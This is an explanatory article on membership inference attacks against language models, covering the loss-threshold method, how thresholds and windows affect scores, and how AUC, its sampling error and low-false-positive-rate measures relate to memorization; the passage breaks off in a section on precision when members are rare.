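# Membership inference attacks on language models: the loss-threshold method and AUC as a measure of memorization

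## Membership inference and the loss of a language model

A membership inference attack is a procedure for deciding whether a machine learning model's training data contained a particular record. For a language model, the record is a piece of text, such as a news article, a page of a novel or an email. The simplest attack measures how well the model predicts the text and classifies the text as training data if the prediction is good enough. The term comes from security research, so the person who runs the test is called an "attacker" even if she works for the company that built the model.

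Researchers evaluate the attack by running it on many texts whose membership in the training data they know, and they report the AUC. This is the probability that the attack rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random outside text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Researchers often treat the AUC as a measure of how much the model memorized. To judge whether it does measure memorization, we need to know what a language model's loss is and why it should be lower on training texts than on others.

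### Next-token prediction and training

A language model takes the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". After "all" is added to the text, the model assigns "the" a probability of 0.77.

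The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82 nats, 0.77 gives 0.26, and 0.08 gives 2.53, while complete certainty in the right token would give zero. The loss on a text x of n tokens is the average of these values:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

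The continuation "all the" therefore has a loss of 0.54 nats per token. Dividing by n keeps long texts from looking hard to predict merely because they are long, since the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities and shrinks with each added token. At every position the model receives the true preceding tokens, even if it would have generated different ones, so anyone who can read the probabilities can compute the loss on any text, including one the model would never produce.

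Training also uses the loss. The developer runs batches of text through the model, computes the average loss, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers it, a method known as gradient descent. The first stage, pretraining, uses enormous collections of text. Two public collections often appear in membership research, the Pile, which Jurafsky and Martin put at 825 gigabytes of English, and Dolma, which has three trillion tokens. In fine-tuning, the developer continues this procedure on a smaller, more specialized set, such as legal or medical documents.

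Pretraining and fine-tuning differ in how often the developer trains the model on each text. Large pretraining runs commonly make a single pass through the data, called an epoch, according to Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over far less data. For this reason, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, expect it to leave a much stronger trace. Each time the developer trains the model on a text counts as one training exposure.

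### The generalization gap

A member is a text that was in the training data, and a non-member, or hold-out text, is a comparable text that was not. The generalization gap is the average loss on hold-out texts minus the average loss on training texts. For example, a model with an average loss of 2.50 nats on hold-out texts and 2.45 nats on training texts has a gap of 0.05 nats. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the gap slightly more abstractly, as an average over all the training sets the developer might have drawn from the same source. In practice, researchers usually have one model with one training set, and measure the gap on that.

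Members tend to have a lower loss than non-members because some of what a model learns is specific to its training text. Each training step raises the probability of the exact tokens in the batch. Much of what the model learns this way, such as spelling, grammar, facts that thousands of pages repeat, and the usual layout of a recipe, lowers the loss on members and non-members alike. But learning an odd turn of phrase or a phone number that appears on only one page lowers the loss only on members.

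Repeated training on a small set of texts makes the separation between training texts and unseen texts easy to see. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text, and held other invented documents back. Since the documents were fictional, the models could hardly complete any of them word for word at the start. The loss on the held-back documents fell at first, as the models picked up facts and style that the documents shared, and then rose. The strongest models eventually memorized the endings of all the training documents, while verbatim completion of the held-back ones stayed near zero throughout. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) likewise reports that memorization grew consistently with the number of epochs. It defines memorization as how much better a model predicts a text when that text is included in training.

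Training on more data reduces how much a model memorizes about each text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings of tokens, which have no general patterns to learn, so anything a model retained had to be about the particular strings. The amount retained levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, their models stored details of individual texts until the dataset exceeded this capacity, and then relied more on patterns that hold across texts.

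Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. They estimated the capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter on far smaller models, but if it held for this one, the model could store roughly 29 billion bits about specific texts, or about 0.002 bits per training token. The average gap would then have to be very small. Some texts could still take up far more than an even share of that capacity, so an average gap near zero does not guarantee a small gap for any single text.

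### The membership game

Researchers formalize membership inference as a game. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the version for language models in *CheckMIABench*. Someone who knows the training data collects some texts that were in it (members) and some that were not (non-members). In each round, she tosses a fair coin to decide which group to use, then draws a text from that group at random. The attacker gets the text and some access to the model, but does not learn the result of the toss. He gives the text a score and compares it with a threshold to guess whether the text is a member. Comparing his guesses with the coin tosses over many rounds shows how good the attack is.

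When members and non-members are drawn from the same source, an attacker who ignores the model will be right half the time in the long run. Wang and colleagues point out that if the attacker beats this baseline, the model must contain some information about its training texts. This inference fails if the two collections differ in some way unrelated to training, because the attacker can then tell them apart from the text alone.

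In the original game defined by Yeom and colleagues, the record comes from the training set on heads and from the whole population on tails, so a record drawn on tails may also be in the training set. Yeom and colleagues allow this overlap because excluding such records would make frequent records rarer on tails than on heads, and the attacker could exploit that difference without consulting the model. With the overlap, a correct answer of "member" sometimes counts as a mistake, but this hardly matters when the population is large.

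The attacker has a text and a model, but the person who runs the game must also know reliably which texts the developer trained on. Few developers publish this information, so much of the research uses Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data.

### What the attacker needs from the model

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model: white-box access, where the attacker can inspect parameters, gradients and internal activations; score-based access, where the attacker can query the model and get probabilities back; and label-only access, which is more restrictive still. The names vary from paper to paper. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* treats score-based access as a kind of black-box access, but Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, call it gray-box and reserve "black-box" for attackers who get only generated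 text.

The loss method requires an intermediate level of access to the model. For any text they choose to submit, the attacker needs the log-probability of each actual token given the tokens before it, but not gradients or the network's internals. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the attacker can run the text through the model and read off these values. Most commercial services return only generated text, so outsiders cannot compute the loss of their models directly, though the developers can.

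An outsider might try to estimate the missing probabilities by sampling. Yi and Li do something close to this. At each position in the text, they ask the model for the next word 100 times, and the simpler version of their method counts how often the true word comes up. This works poorly for rare words. A word with a probability of one in a thousand will fail to appear in 100 draws about nine times out of ten, so it usually gets the same count, zero, as a word with a probability of one in a million. For commercial models, Yi and Li cut the number of draws to 10 to save on fees, which makes the estimate coarser. Their main method gives partial credit for words of similar meaning, so it does not estimate the loss. Results for text-only attacks are therefore weak evidence about the loss-threshold attack, and vice versa.

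### Origins and uses

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, posed the problem for classifiers, models that sort a record into one of a fixed set of classes. Their attacker could submit a record and read the probability the model gave each class. To learn what these outputs look like for members, the attacker first trained several "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target. The attacker knew which records each shadow model had trained on, and so could label its outputs on those records "in" and its outputs on other records "out". The attacker then trained another classifier, the attack model, to tell the two sets of outputs apart, and applied it to the target's outputs.

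Shokri and colleagues' attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against models that Google's online service had built from 10,000 retail shopping records, and 74% against Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%. On hospital discharge records from Texas, its accuracy was above 70%. But many of the target models were badly overfitted. One image classifier labelled only about 20% of new images correctly, and a model of people's movements was right on every training record but on just 66% of the others. A language model pretrained in a single pass over trillions of tokens has a much smaller gap between its performance on training data and on new data, so these early success rates are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on one.

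Yeom and colleagues then dropped the shadow models and the attack model. Their attacker makes one query, computes the loss on the record and compares it with a threshold, which loses some precision. The method applies to language models almost unchanged, since a language model is in effect a classifier that repeatedly picks the next token from its vocabulary. A text of 500 tokens gives 500 predictions, and the attacker averages their losses.

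People run the test for several reasons. The oldest is privacy. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they have the disease. Copyright holders want to know whether a developer used their work, a question that became pressing with lawsuits such as the comedian Sarah Silverman's against OpenAI and Meta, discussed in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023). People who compare models want to detect contamination, because a high benchmark score means less if the questions and answers were in the training data. When a developer has to delete someone's data, for example under the right to erasure in European law, a membership test is one way to check whether the model still carries traces of it.

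The word "memorized", which all of these users might apply to a detected text, has several meanings in the literature, and a text can count as memorized under one but not another. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of membership inference and the success of extraction, in which a model is made to reproduce a training text in its output.

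## Scoring a text by its loss and setting a threshold

The loss-threshold attack, which many papers call LOSS, labels a text a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed value. The attacker has to decide which tokens to count, how much context to give the model and where to set the threshold. Some of these decisions can change the loss by more than training on the text does.

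### Computing the loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30 nats, which add up to 4.61. The loss, also called the mean negative log-likelihood, is 4.61 / 4 = 1.15 nats per token. An attacker would call this text a member if the threshold were 1.5 nats, but would call it a non-member if the threshold were 1 nat.

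Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e to the power of the loss. Here it is 3.16, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens at each step. Others report the per-token probability, which is e to the power of minus the loss, or 0.316. This is the geometric mean of the four probabilities, since their product is 0.01 and the fourth root of 0.01 is 0.316.

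Perplexity always rises with the loss and per-token probability always falls, so all three measures rank texts in the same order. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they therefore give the same AUC. Only the threshold needs converting. For example, a loss below 1.5 nats is equivalent to a perplexity below 4.48 or a per-token probability above 0.223.

The direction of the score varies between papers. *Win-k* (Arkhmammadova, Tamar and Gursoy, 2025) uses the loss as the score, so a low score indicates membership, while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the negative loss, so a high score does. Confusing the two conventions turns an AUC of 0.7 into 0.3.

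### Averaging and text length

If the attacker did not divide the total loss by the number of tokens, n, the scores would mostly reflect length. A text of 50 tokens at 3 nats each has a total loss of 150 nats, and a text of 100 tokens at 2 nats each has a total of 200. The first would look more likely to be a member, even though the model predicts the tokens of the second much better.

The mean solves this problem, but it is unreliable over only a few tokens. In the four-token example, the token with a probability of 0.1 accounts for half of the total loss. If the author had picked a more predictable word there, with a probability of 0.5, the mean loss would have been 0.75 nats instead of 1.15. Averaging over more tokens reduces this variation. For one news text on which they had fine-tuned a small model, Arkhmammadova and colleagues found that averaging log-probabilities over windows of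 consecutive tokens reduced their variance from 4.72 to 1.21. For a non-member, the variance fell from 10.25 to 2.24.

A longer text also has more tokens whose loss can show the effect of training. *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (2025) compared each token's loss with its loss under a reference model, a second model that had not trained on the text. Some tokens revealed more about membership than others, and a whole text's risk of being identified as training data came from many tokens combined.

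Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference on ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, worked better on longer texts. ClinicalBERT is a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so it has no left-to-right probability for a text. Instead of using the usual loss, they hid 15% of the tokens at random, computed the loss on those, and averaged over ten repetitions. The AUC was 0.516 for sequences of 10 to 20 tokens, hardly better than guessing, and 0.662 for those of 20 to 60 tokens. They suggest that longer sentences are more distinctive. Averaging over more tokens probably also helps by reducing noise.

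Length can still bias a comparison after the attacker divides the loss by n. Tokens late in a text are usually easier to predict because the model has more context for them, so long texts tend to have a lower average loss. If the members are mostly long articles and the non-members are short ones, the members' average loss will be lower partly because of their length. Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens avoids this.

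### Context windows

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so the attacker has to divide longer texts. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* compares two ways of doing this with a large version of GPT-2, which has a limit of 1,024 tokens. With separate windows of 1,024 tokens, the model starts each window without any context from earlier ones, and the perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 19.44. With overlapping windows that advance by 512 tokens, nearly every token has at least 512 tokens of context, and the perplexity was 16.44.

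Changing the windows lowered the loss on the same text from 2.97 to 2.80 nats per token. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, estimate that one training exposure lowered the loss of OLMo 2 1B on a document by an average of 0.022 nats per token. The effect of the windows is more than seven times as large, although the models are different. An attacker who scored members with one kind of window and non-members with the other would mostly be measuring the effect of the windows.

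Hugging Face recommends overlapping windows because they come closer to the true probability of the whole text. For membership inference, it may be better to use the same windows as in training, since the model learned the tokens in those contexts. Banaei and colleagues do this, with non-overlapping windows of 4,096 tokens. They could match the windows exactly because they had inserted the documents into the training data themselves, each at the start of a window. They note that this makes detection easier, because documents in ordinary training data may not line up with the windows. An outside attacker usually doesn't know where the developer split the training data, and can only apply the same windowing method to every text.

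Scoring a text also requires deciding how to treat its first and last tokens. Hugging Face's code does not score the first token of a window, because there is no earlier token to predict it from. Many datasets add a special token to mark the end of a document. Before fine-tuning a small Pythia model, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured its loss on student essays as 3.905 nats without the end marker and 5.460 with it. They warn that mixing the two conventions reverses some rankings.

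### Tokenization

The same text can be split into tokens in many ways. A model's vocabulary may contain "cat" as a single token, but also "c" and "at". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, although a standard tokenizer always returns the same one, called the canonical tokenization.

An attacker who has the complete text and the right tokenizer should be able to reproduce the token sequence from training. But if someone has cleaned up the spaces or cut an excerpt in the middle of a word, the tokens around the change will differ from those the model trained on. To avoid this, Banaei and colleagues scored every document from its stored token IDs, without converting it back to text.

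The harm from a tokenization mismatch depends on where it occurs. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical tokenization is in practice the most likely one, and that its probability is very close to the total over all tokenizations of the text. An attacker who tokenizes whole texts in the standard way therefore loses little. A few odd tokens at the edges matter more in short excerpts, and most if only one of the two groups has them, for example because the members come from stored tokens and the non-members from a web page.

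Tokenization also makes losses hard to compare between models. Suppose another model's tokenizer splits the last word of the four-token example in two, and the model gives the pieces probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The word still has a probability of 0.1 and the total loss is still 4.61 nats, but the attacker divides by five tokens instead of four, so the average loss falls from 1.15 to 0.92. A threshold chosen for one model is therefore of little use for another with a different tokenizer.

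### Whole documents and sensitive spans

Most papers average the loss over the entire document, which can hide the memorized short passages that a privacy audit is meant to find. If a 1,000-token document contains a 10-token phone number, and training lowers the loss on the number by 3 nats per token, that lowers the document's average loss by only 0.03 nats.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead average the loss over only the sensitive span, such as a name, an email address or a diagnosis. In one experiment they fine-tuned a Pythia model on invented files about job applicants, in 35 configurations that varied the amount of data and the difficulty of the task. They trained the model twice in each configuration, once until the loss on separate validation texts was lowest and once for longer. Measures computed on only the sensitive span showed more memorization after the longer training in 91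 to 94% of the configurations, compared with 66 to 69% for measures averaged over all tokens.

Scoring a span requires more care in choosing the context. If a student's name appears twice in an essay, the model can copy the second occurrence from the first, so a low loss there is not evidence that the name was in the training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore begin the context just after the previous occurrence. The method also requires someone to mark the sensitive spans in advance, and because the spans are short, their average losses are noisy.

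### Setting the threshold

With a higher threshold, the attacker flags more members but also more non-members. Researchers describe the result with recall (also called the true-positive rate), which is the share of members that the attacker flags, and precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker flags.

Mireshghallah and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the threshold. One is to use the model's average loss on its training data, which developers sometimes publish. The other is to compute the loss on texts the attacker knows are non-members and set the threshold so that 10% of these losses fall below it. They kept the notes they used to set this second threshold separate from the non-members on which they tested the attack, so that the threshold would not be fitted to chance features of the test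 set.

On ClinicalBERT, with equal numbers of members and non-members, using the average training loss as the threshold gave a recall of 55.7% and a precision of 61.5%. The 10% rule gave almost the same precision, 61.2%, but a recall of only 15.6%. These figures imply that the average-loss rule flagged about 35% of the non-members and the 10% rule about 10%. Tightening the 10% rule to 1% reduced recall to 1.1%, about the same as flagging 1% of all texts at random.

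Using the average training loss as the threshold is convenient, but it gives the attacker no control over the false positive rate. The average is also sensitive to the shape of the loss distribution. When Yeom and colleagues used it on image classifiers, it flagged over 99% of the training images, presumably because a few badly predicted images raised the average above the loss of nearly all the others. Precision was 87.4% on photographs in 100 categories but only 50.5% on handwritten digits, where flagging every image would have given 50%.

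The 10% rule controls false positives only if the known non-members resemble the texts the attacker wants to judge. Mireshghallah and colleagues also attacked a version of ClinicalBERT whose training notes each began with the patient's name. Names are hard to predict, so the average loss on members was 2.14 nats, against 1.61 for notes without names. The non-members had no names, and the threshold that flagged 10% of them was 1.32 nats. The attack caught only 7.8% of the members, a smaller share than of the non-members. A text can have a low loss because the model trained on it or because it is easy for any model to predict, and a single threshold can't separate the two cases.

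Separate thresholds for different kinds of text can reduce this problem. Banaei and colleagues report that this improved a stronger attack, which compares the model with a nearly identical one that did not train on the documents being tested. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack caught 3.8% of members with one threshold for all texts and 16.5% with a separate threshold for each source, such as scientific papers or Wikipedia. The attacker then needs enough known non-members from every source. With only 100 from a source, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the one or two texts with the lowest loss.

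### Membership advantage and the generalization gap

Yeom and colleagues measure an attack's success by its membership advantage, which is twice the attacker's probability of guessing correctly in the membership game, minus one. They show that this equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. In the ClinicalBERT test, setting the threshold at the average training loss gave an advantage of about 0.21, while the 10% rule gave about 0.06. Both thresholds used the same scores, so the advantage depends on the threshold as well as the model. Researchers who want to avoid this dependence evaluate the attack at every threshold.

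The central result of Yeom and colleagues links the advantage to the generalization gap. They assume that the loss can never exceed some bound B, and consider an attacker who answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. On non-members, the attacker gives this answer with an average probability equal to their average loss divided by B. On members, the average probability is the members' average loss divided by B. The difference is the advantage:

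advantage = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members) / B = generalization gap / B

If a classifier's loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, B is 1. If the classifier is right on all its training images and on 80% of new ones, the gap is 0.2 and the advantage is also 0.2. The attacker calls an image a member whenever the classifier gets it right.

This result does not transfer directly to language models, because their loss has no upper bound. As the probability of a token approaches zero, its negative logarithm grows without limit, so there is no B to divide by. Part of the argument survives, however. Answering "non-member" with probability loss/B amounts to drawing a threshold at random between 0 and B, which means that gap/B is the average advantage over all the thresholds in that range. Without a bound, we can no longer take an average, but we can still add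 up the advantage over all thresholds t:

generalization gap = ∫ [true-positive rate(t) − false-positive rate(t)] dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

If the gap is positive, at least one threshold must do better than guessing. How much better also depends on how widely the losses vary from text to text. For example, if the gap is 0.05 nats and the losses of members and non-members are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the best threshold has an advantage of about 0.04 when that standard deviation is 0.5 nats and about 0.79 when it is 0.02 nats.

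Yeom and colleagues also analyze an attacker who uses a threshold, but for models that predict a number, such as the right dose of a drug. They assume that the prediction errors follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of σ_S on the training data and a larger one, σ_D, on the whole population. Small errors are then more typical of members and large ones of non-members, and the attacker puts the threshold where the two curves cross. With r = σ_D/σ_S, the advantage is

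erf(r × √(ln r / (r² − 1))) − erf(√(ln r / (r² − 1)))

where erf is the error function, which gives the share of a normal distribution that lies within a certain distance of its centre. If errors are twice as spread out on the population as on the training data, the attacker catches 83% of members and flags 50% of non-members, for an advantage of 0.32. If they are only 10% more spread out, the advantage is about 0.05.

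An attacker who knows only σ_S can use it as the error threshold. Since the average squared error on the training data is σ_S², this is equivalent to setting the loss threshold at the average training loss. On real data, this attacker did much better than the formula predicts, because the training errors were not quite normal and clustered more tightly around zero. Yeom and colleagues then tried the rule on image classifiers, whose loss is unbounded, like a language model's. The results followed the theoretical curve only loosely, though the advantage still tended to grow with overfitting.

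"Privacy Risk in Machine Learning" (Yeom et al., 2018) concludes that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. It demonstrates the second point with a training procedure that leaks membership on purpose. For each training record, the procedure uses secret keys to generate a few random-looking inputs with arbitrary answers, and trains the model on these too. Anyone with the keys can generate the same inputs for any record and check whether the model returns the expected answers. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs.

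With image classifiers, this lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points, and in sufficiently large networks the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9. The attack worked about equally well on handwritten digits, where the accuracy gap between training and test images was below 2 points, and on photographs in 100 categories, where the gap was at least 80 points. A small generalization gap therefore does not prove that a model keeps its training data private, even though an attacker who only compared the losses on ordinary digits would have found very little.

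## Computing the AUC and what it hides

Researchers evaluate a loss-threshold attack at every threshold by plotting a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The AUC is the area under this curve.

### The ROC curve and its area

Suppose a model has losses of 2.1, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4 nats per token on four members, and 2.4, 2.9, 3.3 and 3.8 on four non-members. The table shows how many of them the attack flags at different thresholds:

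| Threshold (nats) | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.2 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2.7 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2.95 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.1 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3.35 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 3.6 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. It goes up by a quarter each time the threshold passes a member's loss and right by a quarter each time it passes a non-member's. The curve for random guessing would on average follow the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, with an area of 0.5 under it. The curve for a perfect attack would reach 100% before moving right, with an area of 1 under it.

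The area here consists of four strips, one for each step to the right. Each is 0.25 wide, and their heights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the total area is 0.625.

The height of a strip is the share of members whose loss is lower than that of one non-member. For the non-member at 2.9 nats it is 0.5, because two of the four members have a lower loss. Averaging the heights therefore gives the share of all member/non-member pairs in which the member has the lower loss. We can check this by counting pairs. The member at 2.1 has a lower loss than all four non-members, the one at 2.6 has a lower loss than three, the one at 3.0 than two, and the one at 3.4 than one, for a total of 10 of 16 pairs, or 0.625.

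If a member and a non-member have the same loss, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. The area under a diagonal step is half a rectangle, so a tie counts as half a pair. For instance, changing the non-member loss of 2.4 nats to 2.6 would give 10.5 pairs and an AUC of 0.656.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. In their example, a reader rated 109 CT images on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The reader rated the abnormal image higher in 2,642 of the 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal image, counting each tie as half, which gives an AUC of 0.893. Ties matter on a five-point scale but are rare with losses, which have many decimal places. Hanley and McNeil stress that the equivalence does not depend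 on the shape of either distribution.

The AUC depends only on the order of the losses, whereas the generalization gap depends on their size. In the example with eight texts, the average loss is 2.775 nats on members and 3.1 on non-members, so the gap is 0.325. If the last non-member had a loss of 8.0 instead of 3.8, the gap would rise to 1.375 and the AUC would still be 0.625.

### Calculating the AUC from the gap

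We can link the AUC to the gap if we assume that the losses of both groups follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ₁ for members and σ₂ for non-members. Take a random non-member and a random member, and subtract the member's loss from the non-member's. The difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is the gap, and its variance is σ₁² + σ₂², because the variances of independent quantities add up. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

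AUC = Φ(gap / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

A gap of 0.02 nats per token is close to Banaei and colleagues' estimate of the average effect of one training exposure. If losses vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups, this gap gives an AUC of Φ(0.02 / 0.424) = Φ(0.047), or about 0.52. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the AUC is Φ(0.47), or about 0.68. To reach 0.68 with the wider spread, the gap would have to be 0.2 nats, ten times as large.

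Most of the spread in losses comes from differences between the texts, not from whether the model trained on them. A collection that mixes poems, source code and standard contracts will have widely varying losses under any model, and short texts vary more than long ones. A researcher could therefore raise the AUC by testing only long contracts, even though the model would have memorized no more. A comparison of two models' AUCs is easier to interpret if the researcher tests both on the same texts.

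### Sampling error

An AUC computed from a limited number of texts will differ somewhat from the value that an unlimited number would give. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, the typical size of this difference. For an AUC of A, with m members and n non-members, it is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random members both have a lower loss than a random non-member. Q₂ is the probability that a random member has a lower loss than both of two random non-members. If the attack has no signal, all three losses come from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the highest, so Q₁ is 1/3, and equally likely to be the lowest, so Q₂ is also 1/3. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error of the AUC is 0.0129.

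A thousand members and a thousand non-members make a million pairs, but the comparisons aren't independent. Each text appears in a thousand pairs, so one unusually easy non-member affects a thousand comparisons. The standard error is therefore larger than the 0.0005 that a million independent comparisons would give. For an attack that does better than chance, Hanley and McNeil suggest approximating Q₁ by A/(2 − A) and Q₂ by 2A²/(1 + A). They found that the standard error hardly changed when they assumed normal, gamma or exponential distributions.

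With 1,000 texts per side, a model that leaks nothing would therefore give an AUC between about 0.475 and 0.525 in 95% of tests. The AUC of 0.52 from the previous example lies inside this range. A researcher would need roughly 2,600 texts per side to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of 0.52 with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Halving the standard error takes four times as many texts.

Comparing two models also takes large samples. According to Hanley and McNeil's tables, distinguishing an AUC of 0.70 from 0.75 with the same reliability requires 652 members and 652 non-members for each model. That figure assumes a separate set of texts for each model. If the researcher can score the same texts with both models, fewer are needed, because the difficulty of the texts affects both results.

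The formula assumes the texts are independent draws. Excerpts from one book share an author, a subject and usually a membership status, so 50 excerpts from each of 20 books are not 1,000 independent texts. The formula also treats the model as fixed. Retraining on the same texts with a different random seed would change the AUC a little, and the standard error does not include that variation.

### Values below 0.5

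An AUC below 0.5 means that a random member has a higher loss than a random non-member more than half the time. If the attack has no signal, this will happen by chance in about half of all tests. It can also happen because the researcher reversed the direction of the score, or because the members are harder to predict, like the ClinicalBERT notes that began with patients' names.

Defences against memorization can produce values below 0.5 too. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that a defence may over-correct, so that the model finds its own training texts less predictable than new ones. An attacker can exploit this by reversing the rule and calling texts with a high loss members. An AUC of 0.3 is then as useful to the attacker as one of 0.7, provided the attacker knows that the rule needs reversing. To put the two cases on the same scale, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use a normalized AUC:

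normalized AUC = 2 × |AUC − ½|

Both 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.4, and the example with eight texts gives 0.25. Chance is 0 and perfect separation is 1.

Because the normalized AUC takes an absolute value, it is nearly always above zero, even when the model has memorized nothing. Sampling error alone gives an average of about 0.02 with 1,000 texts per side and about 0.07 with 100. Averaging over several runs does not remove this, since errors in opposite directions no longer cancel out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore plot the untrained model's score next to their results as a baseline and report the ordinary AUC separately.

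### Averages and the most exposed people

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argues that researchers should not measure privacy with an average. It compares two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right for a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both average 50.05% accuracy, but B is practically useless, while A reliably reveals whether the data of one user in a thousand was used for training.

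The AUC can hide an attack that confidently identifies a small number of members. Suppose an attack does this for 0.1% of members and gives random scores to all other texts. The identified members score higher than every non-member, and the other members score higher than half of the non-members on average, so the AUC is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. (Carlini and colleagues put it at about 51%, which is too high.) A researcher would need about 2.7 million members and as many non-members to distinguish 0.5005 from chance by two standard errors.

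Carlini and colleagues also object that accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally. An attacker who wants to expose someone needs to be right about the people they name as members, but loses little by missing other members. The AUC has a similar weakness because it averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates. More than half of the area usually comes from thresholds that flag over 50% of non-members, and no attacker would use those.

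Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs and tested the loss-threshold attack on these and 25,000 others. The attack was right 60% of the time, but it could confidently identify only non-members. Every image among the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member. Among the 1% with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members.

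As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues propose reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss-threshold attack on their classifier had a true-positive rate of zero. Their own attack, LiRA, which compares the model's loss on a record with the losses of other models trained with and without that record, reached 8.4%. The accuracies were much closer, at 59.4% for the loss-threshold attack and 63.8% for LiRA. An older attack that made confident guesses only about unusual images caught 2.2% of members at the same false-positive rate, although its accuracy of 53.5% was lower than the loss-threshold attack's.

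They ran the same comparison on a small GPT-2, which they trained for 20 epochs on half a million sentences from Wikipedia. The loss-threshold attack had an accuracy of 50.0% and caught 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it did no better than guessing on either measure. LiRA had an accuracy of 65.6% and caught 1.4% of members at the same false-positive rate. LiRA's results are evidence that such long training left traces of the members, but differences in difficulty between sentences were probably large enough to hide those traces in the raw loss.

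An attack with a respectable AUC can still have a low true-positive rate at strict thresholds. In the normal model with a gap of 0.02 nats and a standard deviation of 0.03, the AUC is 0.68, but an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% catches only 4.8% of members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker catches 0.8%. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the attacker catches 1.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, barely more than the 1% caught by flagging texts at random.

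A practical disadvantage of the strict rate is that it depends on very few texts. With 1,000 non-members, a single text sets the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 10,000, about ten lie below the threshold, and a different sample could easily have had seven or thirteen. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole ROC curve, so that readers do not have to rely on one point, and using logarithmic axes, which spread out the region of low false-positive rates.

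### Precision when members are rare

Most evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members. A real attacker may be looking for a few members among many candidates, and the share of flagged texts that are really members, the precision, can then be far lower. If π is the share of members among the candidates, then

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

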